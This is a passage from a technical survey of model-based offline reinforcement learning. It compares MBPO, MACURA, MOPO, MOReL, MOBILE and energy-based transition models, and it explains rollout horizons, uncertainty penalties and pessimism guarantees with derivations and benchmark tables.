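After the 1,000 real steps, the algorithm retrains the networks and repeats the cycle. It chooses a new network at every rollout step, which is the TS1 scheme from PETS, so epistemic uncertainty enters the rollouts as if it were noise. With k = 1, the model generates 400 steps for every real one, which allows many more policy updates than a model-free algorithm can normally make without becoming unstable.

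Janner and colleagues tested MBPO on full-length MuJoCo tasks with five runs each. After 300,000 steps on Ant, a four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well as SAC did after 3 million. It learned Hopper from the equivalent of 14 minutes of real-time experience and Walker2d from 40 minutes. PETS, which plans with its model instead of training a policy, performed poorly on Ant. To check that the model was responsible for MBPO's speed, Janner and colleagues ran SAC on Hopper with as many updates per real step as MBPO but without model-generated data, and it learned only slightly faster than ordinary SAC.

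The horizon mattered less than the theory might suggest. MBPO kept k at 1 on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and gradually raised it to 15 on Hopper and to 25 on Ant and Humanoid. In the Hopper ablation, the increasing schedule did best, but a fixed horizon of 1 kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps worked less well, and those of 500 steps were too inaccurate for effective learning. When Janner and colleagues used the model only to improve the critic's targets for real steps, single-step rollouts were also hard to beat.

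Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024) provide independent support for short rollouts in *Stealing That Free Lunch*. Their version of MBPO used only one-step rollouts and learned as efficiently as the original on six OpenAI Gym tasks. The best horizon may be different in offline RL. Some offline methods do better with longer rollouts if the uncertainty penalty is also larger, and NEUBAY, a recent Bayesian method, relies on long rollouts.

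*Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (Zhang, Kuppannagari and Prasanna, 2020) also uses only single steps, but chooses the starting states to make the predicted data more diverse. In preliminary experiments, the method matched MBPO's performance with a quarter of the policy updates. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary validation error bounds the error of a one-step rollout. But only the starting states come from real data. The current policy chooses the actions, and when it prefers an action missing from the data, even a single step requires extrapolation. Offline, this can happen in every rollout.

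Janner and colleagues conclude that MBPO's ensembles and short rollouts are together enough to prevent model exploitation. Their direct evidence is a comparison of the trained policy's returns in the model and in the simulator. The two were highly correlated on Hopper, and the model tended to underestimate the true return on the other tasks. The ensemble had seven members on every task, and the paper does not include an ablation on its size, so the experiments do not show how much the ensemble contributes. Fresh data could also correct the model throughout training.

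### Stopping where the ensemble is uncertain

MBPO sets the horizon by training time alone, so all rollouts in a given cycle have the same length, even if some leave familiar states immediately. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) replaces this schedule with a test at each step. Its algorithm, MACURA, computes an uncertainty u by comparing the Gaussians predicted by each pair of ensemble members and averaging the differences. It measures these differences with a variant of the Jensen–Shannon divergence that has an exact formula for Gaussians. Because u depends on the members' variances as well as their means, it is a broader measure than ensemble disagreement.

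If u is below a threshold κ, MACURA stores the predicted step and continues. Otherwise, it discards the step and ends the rollout. To set κ, it takes the 95th percentile of u over the first steps of many parallel rollouts, all of which start from real states. It averages this value over all rounds so far and multiplies the average by a scaling factor ξ. No rollout may exceed ten steps.

MACURA also comes with a bound, which limits the difference in return between short rollouts in the model and the same rollouts in the real environment. If the model error stays below 0.01 wherever the rollout is allowed to go, γ = 0.99 and the maximum reward is 1, the correction for a ten-step rollout is about 1.04, while the highest possible ten-step return is about 9.56. This bound is informative, unlike MBPO's, because it ignores everything after the last step, where learning relies on the critic's estimate.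 (Offline, that last state can cause a separate problem, known as the edge-of-reach problem.)

However, the algorithm cannot check the condition in the bound. MACURA limits the uncertainty u on the assumption that u reflects the true error. This assumption requires each network to be flexible enough to represent the dynamics. If all the networks make the same mistake, u stays low and the rollout continues. The theorem also requires the rollout to stop when the real trajectory would leave the trusted region. MACURA has no access to that trajectory, so it stops the rollout when the predicted trajectory leaves the region.

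On MuJoCo tasks, MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO, especially on Ant and Humanoid, and often ended with a better policy than SAC. Some of the advantage comes from exploration, since in the main comparison MACURA added random noise to its actions in the real environment and MBPO did not. When Frauenknecht and colleagues removed the noise on Humanoid, MACURA's performance fell considerably.

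The tests of ξ are more relevant to pessimism. A high value led to model exploitation, as expected, but a very low value also made learning unstable, even though the agent could still collect data. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect that rejecting every doubtful prediction leaves the critic with too narrow a set of predicted steps, and that the critic overfits to them.

MACURA tests each step separately, so a long series of acceptable errors can still add up. Its successor, Infoprop, also tracks the uncertainty accumulated along the rollout. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports that this allows considerably longer rollouts, with state-of-the-art results on several MuJoCo tasks, but that the rest of MBPO needs changes to benefit fully. Infoprop assumes that the ensemble is right on average. In their 2026 paper, Frauenknecht and colleagues make this assumption only in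 the region where the ensemble is sufficiently certain. The ensemble's own uncertainty defines this region, so a mistake shared by all its members can still fall inside it.

### Training for longer predictions

Janner and colleagues mention two other remedies, which change the model itself. Talvitie (2014, 2016) trained models on their own outputs. The model receives a state it predicted earlier, and its target is the next state in the real data, so it can learn to correct its typical drift. This works only while the predicted and recorded states are close, because otherwise the recorded next state is not a sensible target.

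A multi-step model instead predicts many future steps at once from a single real state, so it never has to take its own predictions as input. A recent example is the diffusion world model in Ding (2026), a Princeton thesis in *Reinforcement Learning*. Diffusion models generate data by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Ding combines the diffusion world model with three offline algorithms, including a pessimistic form of Q-learning, and compares it with a one-step dynamics model.

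A model that predicts many steps at once doesn't feed its own predictions back in as inputs, but it still has to extrapolate for unfamiliar actions. A dataset also covers a smaller share of ten-action sequences than of single actions, because there are far more possible sequences.

Multi-step models also make it harder to evaluate a new policy. With a one-step model, the policy chooses each action after seeing the predicted state. A multi-step model must receive all the actions in advance or predict them itself, and if it learns to predict them from the data, its predictions reflect the earlier policies that collected the data, not the new one. Joining several multi-step predictions into a longer rollout also feeds the model's predictions back into it, because each prediction starts from the state where the previous one ended.

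### Failures on the DeepMind Control tasks

Short rollouts limit compounding error, but MBPO can fail even when every rollout is a single step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil compared it with SAC on fifteen tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, which uses the same physics engine as the Gym tasks and includes similar robots. With the settings that had worked in Gym, MBPO never improved on its random initial policy in six of the tasks, while SAC learned all six. Aligned Latent Models, another Dyna-style method, failed on the same six.

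On the six failed tasks, the learned models were poor even on their own training data. Their average error stayed above 25% of the size of the correct output, and on the Hopper tasks it was above 100%. In Gym, it settled well below 25%. Adding more predicted data to the training batches lowered the returns, and on humanoid-stand even a small share lowered them severely. A search over 174 hyperparameter settings found none that worked consistently.

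Barkley and Fridovich-Keil then replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which gave MBPO perfect one-step predictions. The policies improved on tasks where they had not improved before, but on four of the six tasks in this test, MBPO still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. Another possible cause was the large number of updates per real step, which can make networks less able to learn. Periodically resetting the actor and critic let MBPO overtake ordinary SAC on two tasks with a four-legged robot, but on most tasks SAC with the same resets did better still. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil conclude that the gap between the two benchmarks is fundamental, at least for this type of Dyna-style method. They make an exception for DreamerV3, which trains its policy on rollouts in a learned compressed representation of the state and performs very well on the Control Suite.

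In the strongest reply, a year later, the same two researchers traced most of the failures to two details of how MBPO trains its networks (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL*).

- **Scale of the targets.** Each network learns to predict the state and the reward together. On humanoid-stand, their scales were so different that the networks barely learned the reward and predicted values near zero. Because 95% of each training batch was predicted data, the critic learned that almost nothing earns a reward. Normalising each target separately corrected this.
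- **Predicting changes.** MBPO's networks predict the change in the state, s′ − s, which usually helps because most quantities change slowly. On humanoid-stand, this inflated the predicted variance and produced unreliable data. Predicting s′ directly reduced the variance.

Neither change was enough alone. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks classed as failures in the later paper, and it still performed well in Gym. The other two are Hopper tasks, whose state includes a contact sensor. Its signal jumps abruptly, so a single Gaussian describes it badly. Without the sensor, the corrected MBPO matched SAC on only one of the two tasks. The sensor probably doesn't fully explain the problem, because MBPO also did worse than SAC on Hopper when its predictions were perfect.

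The follow-up also tested whether uncertainty estimates could have prevented the damage. It ran MACURA and M2AC (Pan et al., 2020) on humanoid-stand. M2AC keeps the predicted steps on which the ensemble agrees most and subtracts an uncertainty penalty from their rewards. Neither method did better than a random policy without the two corrections, but both recovered with them.

A likely reason is that all the networks learned from the same badly scaled targets and so made the same mistake about the reward, which comparing them would not reveal. M2AC's penalty, which guards against overly optimistic predictions, also lowered predicted rewards that were already too low.

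The evidence comes from one task, with one-step rollouts and no exhaustive tuning of either method. MACURA could only accept or reject single steps, so the experiment did not test its main purpose, choosing rollout length. Still, the result is a reason for caution about offline methods that use the same kind of ensemble, because researchers usually test them on D4RL's Gym robots, where MBPO's original training targets work well.

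## Penalising uncertain predictions: MOPO and MOReL

MBPO's advantage over SAC on two offline tasks also appeared in a broader test. Yu and colleagues ran unmodified MBPO on twelve D4RL datasets and compared it with published scores for SAC. MBPO did better on eleven, with an average normalized score of 23.5 against 4.1. A score of 23.5 is still poor, and some results varied widely between runs. On the medium HalfCheetah data, MBPO averaged 28.3 with a standard deviation of 22.7.

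MBPO has no way to avoid regions where its model is wrong. MOPO (model-based offline policy optimization) adds one by subtracting an uncertainty penalty from every predicted reward. *MOReL* (Kidambi et al., 2020), published at about the same time, instead ends a rollout as soon as it reaches a state and action for which the model looks unreliable. Both methods train the policy in a pessimistic MDP, an altered version of the learned model whose returns are meant to be lower bounds on true returns.

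### From model error to a lower bound

MOPO's penalty comes from an exact formula for the difference between a policy's return in the model and its true return. Let V(s) be the return that policy π would earn on average in the real environment from state s onwards, and define

G(s,a) = E[V(s′)] with s′ from T̂ − E[V(s′)] with s′ from T.

G measures how much better off the robot appears after one predicted step than it would be after the real one. If the model predicts that the robot stays upright, in a state worth 90, but in reality it falls into a state worth 10, G is 80. The telescoping lemma, which Yu and colleagues adapt from earlier work, states that

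J(π, M̂) − J(π, M) = γ · E[G(s₀,a₀) + γG(s₁,a₁) + γ²G(s₂,a₂) + …],

where the states and actions come from a rollout of π in the model.

To prove it, let W_j be the return when the model generates the first j transitions and the real environment generates all later ones. W₀ is then the true return, and W_j approaches the model's return as j grows. W_j and W_{j+1} differ only in whether the real environment or the model produces one particular next state, so

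W_{j+1} − W_j = γ^{j+1} · E[G(s_j,a_j)].

When these differences are added up, every intermediate W cancels and only the two returns remain.

The lemma suits offline learning because its rollouts take place in the model, where the agent can generate as many as it needs. It also includes model errors only at the states and actions the policy visits in those rollouts, while MBPO's bound adds a worst-case term for any change of policy. However, G depends on the true dynamics and on V, which are both unknown.

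Yu and colleagues therefore replace G with something larger that depends only on the error of the dynamics. If all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, every value lies between 0 and r_max/(1 − γ). When two distributions over next states have total variation distance d, their expected values can then differ by at most d · r_max/(1 − γ). Hence

|G(s,a)| ≤ c · d(T̂(s,a), T(s,a)), with c = r_max/(1 − γ).

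(The paper uses the same constant for rewards between −r_max and r_max, but with this definition of d it should then be twice as large.)

Another option is to assume that similar states have similar values. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then |G| is at most L times the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. When the model and the environment are both deterministic, this is the distance between the predicted and the true next state. Yu and colleagues prefer total variation because L is generally impossible to check. But on D4RL's deterministic robot tasks, total variation is as uninformative as it was in MBPO's bound, so only the Wasserstein version could give a useful bound.

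An admissible error estimator is a function u(s,a) that is never smaller than the distance d between the true and learned dynamics. Given such a function, MOPO trains in an MDP M̃ with the learned dynamics and the penalised reward

r̃(s,a) = r(s,a) − λu(s,a), where λ = γc.

The penalty at each step is at least as large as the inflation possible under the lemma, so J(π, M) ≥ J(π, M̃) for every policy π.

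Let π̂ be the best policy in M̃, and let ε_u(π) be the expected discounted sum of u along rollouts of π in the model. Theorem 4.4 guarantees that, for every policy π,

J(π̂, M) ≥ J(π, M) − 2λε_u(π).

The proof is one chain:

J(π̂, M) ≥ J(π̂, M̃) ≥ J(π, M̃) = J(π, M̂) − λε_u(π) ≥ J(π, M) − 2λε_u(π).

The first step uses the lower bound, and the second holds because π̂ is the best policy in M̃. The error term appears twice because M̃ subtracts the penalty from π's return and because the model may also underestimate that return by as much as the penalty.

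The learned policy should therefore do about as well as any policy whose rollouts stay where the model is accurate, including the policy that collected the data. With γ = 0.99, a maximum reward of 1 and u = 0.001 at every step, the return of π̂ is at most 19.8 below that of π, out of a maximum of 100. With u = 0.01, the bound on the loss is 198, which exceeds the maximum return and so guarantees nothing.

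### What MOPO penalises in practice

In this example λ is 99, so a total variation error of 0.01 lowers the reward by 0.99, nearly the whole reward for a step. The penalty has to be this large because one wrong prediction can put the robot in a state it could not really have reached. The policy's estimated return then includes all the rewards that follow, which may be worth up to 100.

Yu and colleagues used values of λ between 0.5 and 5, mostly 1, which they tuned for each dataset. They argue that the theoretical value no longer applies once u is a heuristic, and that λ should be larger if u underestimates the error and smaller if u overestimates it. Their u is

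u(s,a) = max_i ‖Σ_i(s,a)‖,

where Σ_i is the covariance matrix that ensemble member i predicts and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The paper calls u the maximum standard deviation, although the formula uses variances.

MOPO's penalty is an aleatoric quantity because it uses the variances that the ensemble members output and ignores the spread of their means. In the earlier example of the robot's speed, the penalty would be the same near the data and far from it, even though the members disagree much more far from the data.

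Yu and colleagues wanted to capture both kinds of uncertainty and took the maximum over the ensemble to be more conservative, but they acknowledge that u has no theoretical guarantee. It may work on D4RL because the simulated physics is deterministic, so any variance the networks learn there reflects their difficulty in fitting the data, which is a kind of model error. In an environment with real randomness, the penalty would partly measure noise.

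Later papers do not always describe the penalty correctly. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, present it as the spread of the next states that different ensemble members predict. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as the variance of the next state under the model, which for an ensemble would include disagreement between members. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) correctly labels it "max aleatory", but wrongly adds that Yu and colleagues tried nothing else. Yu and colleagues also test the average predicted variance, ensemble disagreement and the true prediction error in their appendix. They could compute the true error only because they had the simulator.

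| Penalty | HalfCheetah, mixed data | Walker2d, mixed data | HalfCheetah jumping | Ant at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 6,406 ± 35 | 1,916 ± 611 | 4,017 ± 144 | 2,531 ± 137 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 ± 115 | 1,924 ± 752 | 3,577 ± 461 | 2,256 ± 288 |
| None | 6,409 ± 429 | 1,421 ± 359 | −981 ± 5,625 | 19 ± 49 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 ± 148 | not available | 3,819 ± 136 | not available |

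These are raw returns, not normalized scores. On the mixed HalfCheetah data, removing the penalty left the average unchanged but made the runs less consistent. On the two tasks that require new behaviour, jumping and running at an angle, removing it greatly reduced returns. Using the true model error as the penalty did slightly better than MOPO's estimate on one task and slightly worse on the other. Yu and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that their estimate is good. Another possible explanation is that these tasks need a penalty, but not an accurate one.

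### MOPO on the benchmark and outside the data

MOPO averaged 36.7 on D4RL, compared with 23.5 for MBPO. It had the best score on all three mixed (medium-replay) datasets but did less well on the medium ones. On medium Walker2d data, MOPO scored 17.8, while BRAC-v, a model-free method that keeps the policy close to the data, scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that the medium data contain too little variety in actions for the model to generalise.

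MOPO failed most clearly on the medium-expert Hopper data, where it scored 23.7, compared with 56.0 for unpenalised MBPO and 111.9 for behaviour cloning, which imitates the recorded actions. A cloned policy stays close to the data, so the model's error along its rollouts should be small, and Theorem 4.4 would then guarantee that MOPO performs nearly as well. MOPO scored far lower, so at least one of the theorem's conditions did not hold. The estimator may have understated the model's error, λ was far below its theoretical value, and SAC may not have found the best policy in the penalised model.

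Yu and colleagues also built two tasks in which imitation cannot succeed. In the first, they recorded a million steps of SAC training HalfCheetah to run, then recalculated the rewards to count height as well as speed. In the second, the data came from the four-legged Ant learning to run straight ahead, and the new reward favoured running at 30 degrees to that direction.

On the jumping task, MOPO's average return was 4,017, more than twice the 1,809 of the best attempt in the data. MBPO reached 2,971, and the best model-free method reached 1,070. The improvement was much smaller on the angled run, where MOPO averaged 2,531, compared with 2,333 for BRAC-v and 2,312 for the best attempt in the data. In both tasks, the rollouts used random actions, which worked better than the policy's own, perhaps because they explored more unfamiliar states.

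This generalisation did not extend to harder versions of the angled run. At 45 degrees, MOPO scored 2,571, against 3,169 for the best attempt in the data. At 60 degrees, its average was 841 with a standard deviation of 1,104, and at 90 degrees its average was −503. When the task was too far from the data, the penalty did not keep the policy as good as the best recorded behaviour.

Results were also mixed in a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent sets the doses of two drugs. MOPO averaged 13,485, above the 11,709 of BEAR, another model-free method that stays near the data, but below the 15,986 of the best attempt in the recorded data. MOPO's standard deviation over three runs was 3,901.

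### MOReL's boundary around the known region

MOReL classifies every state-action pair as known or unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the total variation distance between the true and learned dynamics is at most α. Otherwise it is unknown, even if the model happens to be accurate there.

In the pessimistic MDP, M̂_p, known pairs follow the learned dynamics. An unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, where the agent stays forever and receives a reward of −κ on every step. With κ = 1, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, reaching HALT is worth −100, the lowest possible return.

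Kidambi and colleagues bound the return in this MDP from both sides. Let d₀ be the total variation distance between the true and estimated distributions of starting states, and let

Δ = 2r_max d₀/(1 − γ) + 2γr_max α/(1 − γ)².

For κ = r_max, Theorem 1 states that every policy satisfies

J(π, M̂_p) ≤ J(π, M) + Δ and

J(π, M̂_p) ≥ J(π, M) − Δ − 2r_max E[γ^T]/(1 − γ),

where T is the time at which π first takes an unknown action in the real environment. By the first inequality, the pessimistic MDP can overestimate a policy by at most Δ. The second limits how much it can underestimate one, and the limit depends on how soon the policy leaves the known region. A policy that leaves after 100 steps may lose up to 73 points, while one that leaves after 500 steps loses at most 1.3, in addition to Δ.

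The model must be very accurate inside the known region. With α = 0.01, the second part of Δ is 198, almost the full range of possible returns, and reducing it to 2 requires an α of about 0.0001. As the dataset grows, Δ shrinks to zero, leaving only the loss from the best policy's visits to the unknown region. Kidambi and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can improve on this loss by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case.

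The algorithm tested in the MOReL paper cannot guarantee that a state-action pair meets the definition of known. Instead, it trains four networks with different initial weights and data orderings, and treats a pair as unknown if the largest distance between any two of their mean predictions exceeds a threshold. In the robot-speed example, this distance is 0.2 near the data and 4 far from it, so a threshold of 1 would separate the two cases that MOPO's penalty treats alike. A pair would still count as known if all four networks made the same mistake on it.

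MOReL sets its threshold for model disagreement at the dataset average plus a tuned number of standard deviations. If disagreement exceeds this threshold during a rollout, the rollout ends immediately with a reward well below the lowest in the dataset.

Kidambi and colleagues used Hopper to test how strict the threshold should be. In this experiment, crossing it ended the rollout without an extra negative reward.

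| Threshold, as a multiple of the largest disagreement in the dataset | Return in the pessimistic MDP | True return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,315 | 2,082 |
| 0.2 | 2,480 | 3,244 |
| 0.5 | 3,075 | 3,360 |
| 1 | 3,543 | 3,596 |
| 5 | 3,246 | 3,028 |
| No threshold | 3,656 | 2,810 |

With thresholds up to 1, the model's return was below the true return. With a looser threshold it was above the true return, and with no threshold the model overestimated the policy's return by 846 points. The strictest threshold also gave a poor policy. According to Kidambi and colleagues, frequent abrupt endings make the return hard to optimise.

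Ending a rollout was enough of a penalty because rewards in these robot tasks are mostly positive, so stopping early reduces the total reward. In a task where every step has a negative reward, stopping early would increase the total, so HALT would need a negative reward too.

The MOReL paper first compares its method with earlier model-free methods on 20 robot-dataset combinations. MOReL had the highest average return on 12, and the next best method led on 5. A version without the threshold initially learned about as well as some of the earlier methods, but on three of the four robots its true return fell after a few hundred policy updates, a sign of model exploitation. The D4RL scores below are averaged over each robot's four datasets and include conservative Q-learning (CQL), a pessimistic model-free method, for comparison.

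| Robot | MBPO | MOPO | MOReL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 29.0 | 48.5 | 40.3 | 47.1 |
| Hopper | 28.8 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 64.3 |
| Walker2d | 12.8 | 28.8 | 65.1 | 53.2 |
| All twelve datasets | 23.5 | 36.7 | 64.4 | 54.9 |

MOReL beat MOPO on all eight Hopper and Walker2d datasets but lost to it on all four HalfCheetah datasets. This doesn't show that a hard boundary is better than a soft penalty, because the two methods also measure uncertainty differently and train their policies with different algorithms, and both papers tuned their settings by testing policies in the real simulator.

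### Crossing a short unfamiliar passage

A small example shows how the penalty and the boundary differ. Suppose the robot can stay on familiar ground and earn a reward of 0.5 per step, which is worth 50 with γ = 0.99. It can also cross an unfamiliar strip for three steps with no reward, then run on familiar ground and earn 1 per step. If the model is right about the strip, crossing is worth 0.99³ × 100, or about 97.

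A soft penalty subtracts λu from the reward on each of the three steps of the crossing, or 2.97λu in total after discounting. The policy crosses if λu is below about 15.8. At the theoretical λ of 99, the total variation error must therefore be below 0.16 per step. If the robot actually fell with probability 0.16 at each step, and received no reward afterwards, it would get across 59% of the time and crossing would be worth about 57. At this error, the penalty lowers the estimated value of crossing to 50, the same as staying, which is a slight underestimate, as expected of a lower bound.

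If λ were 1 and u were still the total variation error, the total penalty for the crossing could not exceed 2.97, so the policy would cross even if a fall were certain. MOPO's practical u is on a different scale, so a λ of 1 would not necessarily make the penalty this weak, but only tuning ensures that it is large enough.

MOReL does not penalise crossing the strip if disagreement there is even slightly below the threshold. If disagreement is above the threshold, the first step leads to HALT and crossing is worth −99, so the policy stays where it is even if the model is right.

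Yu and colleagues favour the soft penalty because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. However, the model may be wrong to predict that the robot crosses the strip safely. Once the simulated robot reaches the far side, u is small again and the policy collects full rewards there. MOReL's boundary prevents this, provided that the ensemble's predictions disagree in the strip.

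### Penalising disagreement about value

Uncertainty about the next state matters only if it affects the return the robot can achieve. If five ensemble members predict very different speeds, but the critic assigns a value of 80 to all five predicted states, the error makes little difference. In another state, the members might agree closely on the robot's lean, but one predicts a lean just past the point of falling. The critic's values might then be 80, 80, 80, 80 and 10, with a standard deviation of 28. A penalty on state disagreement would be large in the first case and small in the second, even though the second case needs the larger penalty.

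*Model-Bellman Inconsistency for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced MOBILE, which measures disagreement in values instead. Each ensemble member samples possible next states, and the critic's estimates for them are averaged to give one value q_i per member. In the form that Fang and colleagues use for their own variant, the target for the critic is

r − λ · std(q₁, …, q_B) + γ · mean(q₁, …, q_B),

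where B is the number of members. The penalty enters the Bellman update directly.

This is closer to the quantity G in the telescoping lemma, which also measures a difference in value. MOPO's theory had to replace G with a worst case over all possible value functions. The MOBILE paper argues that the error in the Bellman update is what matters and that MOPO's penalties bound it only loosely, and it reports that its own estimate is significantly closer. However, MOBILE compares the ensemble members with one another, not with the real environment, and it uses the learned critic in place of the true V. If the critic wrongly assigns similar values to a fall and a stable stride, the penalty disappears.

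The MOBILE paper reports better results than earlier methods on most tasks in D4RL and in NeoRL, another offline benchmark. In the comparison by Fang and colleagues, MOBILE averages 80.0 over the twelve D4RL datasets and MOPO averages 70.3. MOPO's average in its original paper was 36.7, and the increase is probably due to a different dataset version and new tuning. MOBILE's lead over MOPO is therefore smaller than the original papers suggest.

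Sampling adds error to the penalty. *Deterministic Uncertainty Propagation for Improved Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that a practical number of samples gives a poor approximation of the mean and variance of the critic's target, so it calculates the uncertainty deterministically. *VIPO*, a 2026 conference paper, considers heuristic uncertainty estimates unreliable in general and improves the model itself by adding a loss term during training. This term reduces the inconsistency between values learned directly from the data and values calculated with the model.

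### Energy-based models

A Gaussian model has a further weakness when two very different outcomes are possible. If a robot's foot may either grip or slip, the mean prediction lies between the two, in a state that never occurs. An energy-based transition model can represent both outcomes. Its network takes a state, an action and a candidate next state, and outputs a scalar energy E(s,a,s′). The probability of s′ is proportional to exp(−E), so plausible next states have low energy, and they can form several separate groups. To make a prediction, the algorithm starts from a guess for s′ and repeatedly moves it towards lower energy, adding some random noise each time.

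Fang and colleagues train such a model to give the recorded next state a lower energy than 20 false ones. Their method, MC-ETM, makes the false states by compressing the true next state into a short code, perturbing the code and decoding it. The resulting states are close to the true one, so the network can't reject them as easily as random noise. MC-ETM then combines both forms of pessimism. It ends a rollout when the lowest-energy next state it finds is still above an energy threshold, and applies a value penalty like MOBILE's everywhere else.

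The threshold is poorly justified because it tests the overall level of the energy, which training leaves undetermined. Adding any amount that depends only on s and a to the energy changes neither the predicted probabilities nor the training loss, because the loss only compares next states for the same s and a. High energy can still mark unfamiliar actions if the network happens to generalise that way. Fang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between energy and prediction error on medium HalfCheetah data to which they had added artificially perturbed samples. The thresholds they chose for the twelve datasets range from −10 to 5.

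MC-ETM averaged 80.8 on D4RL, only 0.8 points more than MOBILE. The preprint's conclusion still has a blank where the percentage improvement should be. The ablation is more informative than the benchmark comparison because it removes the boundary and the penalty one at a time from the same algorithm.

| Medium dataset | Full method | Without the boundary | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 107.0 | 93.5 | 69.3 |
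| Walker2d | 92.7 | 89.5 | 66.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 76.9 | 73.6 | 54.9 |

Removing the penalty lowered the average score by 29 points, and removing the boundary lowered it by 7. Fang and colleagues explain that some unreliable predictions pass the energy test, and that without a penalty the policy exploits them. But their rollouts last at most five steps, so there is less for the boundary to prevent than in MOReL, where a rollout can continue for hundreds of steps.

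## What theory says pessimism guarantees

The theorems behind MOPO and MOReL are special cases of a more general result about what pessimism can guarantee and what data it needs. The main argument applies even to problems without dynamics.

### Two arms and a lower confidence bound

A bandit is a decision problem with a single state, in which each action, or arm, gives a random reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. The log contains 1,000 tries of arm A, with an average reward of 0.6, and two tries of arm B, which both gave a reward of 1. A greedy learner picks B because its average is higher.

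Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie call the foundation of supervised learning, limits how far an average of n independent rewards is likely to be from the true mean. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

Γ = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

At 95% confidence, Γ is 0.043 for A and 0.96 for B. Subtracting Γ from the average gives the lower confidence bound, which is about 0.56 for A and 0.04 for B. A pessimistic learner picks the arm with the highest lower bound, so it picks A.

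Let μ be an arm's true mean and μ̂ its average in the log, and suppose that both intervals contain the true means. (With 95% confidence in each, this happens at least 90% of the time.) If â is the pessimist's choice and b is any arm, then

μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(b) − Γ(b) ≥ μ(b) − 2Γ(b).

The pessimist can therefore do worse than b by at most 2Γ(b), which depends only on how often b appears in the log. Whatever the rewards are, this limit is 0.086 for A and 1.92 for B, and the limit for B is too large to guarantee anything.

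For a greedy learner, the same steps give a bound of Γ(b) + Γ(â), and â may be the least-tried arm. *Optimizing Pessimism in Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2022) makes the same comparison for contextual bandits, where the best arm depends on the state. Without pessimism, its bound depends on the most uncertain arm in each state.

### Covering one good policy instead of every policy

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends the argument to tasks with many steps. Its algorithm, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts a penalty Γ(s,a) from every Bellman update, whereas many online algorithms add a similar term to encourage exploration. Γ must be chosen so that, with high probability, it is at least as large as the error in the estimated update for every state and action at once.

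If Γ meets this condition, the learned policy π̂ is nearly as good as the optimal policy π* wherever the data cover π*. In the discounted form that *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives,

J(π*, M) − J(π̂, M) ≤ 2E[Γ(s₀,a₀) + γΓ(s₁,a₁) + γ²Γ(s₂,a₂) + …],

where the states and actions come from running π* in the real environment. MOPO's bound has the same form, but its rollouts take place in the model. In both, errors in places that the comparison policy never visits drop out.

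With γ = 0.99 and Γ = 0.1 at every step, the loss is at most 20 out of 100. But reducing Γ to 0.1 using Hoeffding's inequality directly, with values of up to 100, would take about 1.8 million samples of a single state and action, more than the total number of steps in a D4RL medium dataset. Practical guarantees therefore require sharing information between similar states.

The usual measure of how well data cover a policy π is the coverage coefficient,

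C_π = max over (s,a) of d_π(s,a) / ρ(s,a).

Here d_π(s,a) is the share of time π spends on the pair (s,a), with later steps counting for less, and ρ(s,a) is the pair's share of the data. In the bandit, the coefficient is 1.002 for always choosing A and 501 for always choosing B. It is infinite for a policy that uses a pair missing from the data.

Earlier guarantees for learning without pessimism required a finite coefficient for every policy. A walking robot's log, for example, would have to cover whatever any policy might do, including all the ways the robot could fall. With pessimism, the coefficient has to be finite for only one good policy, and the learner competes with whichever policies the log covers well. Pessimism can't remove the requirement altogether because, as Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, reliable improvement is impossible without further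 assumptions when the target policy's coefficient is infinite.

### The best policy against the worst plausible model

Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, prove a guarantee for learned dynamics models. Their algorithm, constrained pessimistic policy optimization (CPPO), starts with a class of candidate models and finds the one that gives the logged steps the highest likelihood. It then keeps every candidate whose predictions on the logged steps are close to that model's, as measured by the average squared total variation distance. If K is the set of models it keeps, CPPO chooses the policy that solves

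max over π of min over M′ in K of J(π, M′).

This is the maximin formulation: CPPO judges each policy by its return in the worst model that is still consistent with the data. Suppose three models of the walking robot fit the log about equally well and predict these returns:

| Policy | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | 50 | 51 | 49 | 49 |
| Long strides | 75 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
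| Leaning far forward | 95 | 95 | 20 | 20 |

CPPO chooses long strides. An agent that maximised expected return over the three models would lean instead, because leaning has the highest average, 70 against 68.3.

The worst case here is a single model that must be consistent with all the logged data. A per-step penalty is cruder because it allows the worst possible model error at each step independently.

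For rewards between 0 and 1, Theorem 1 states that if the true dynamics are among N candidates and the data contain n steps, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

J(π, M) − J(π̂, M) ≤ c / (1 − γ)² · √(C†_π · ln(c′N/δ) / n),

where c and c′ are constants that the theorem leaves unspecified. A version for infinite classes replaces N with a measure of the class's size.

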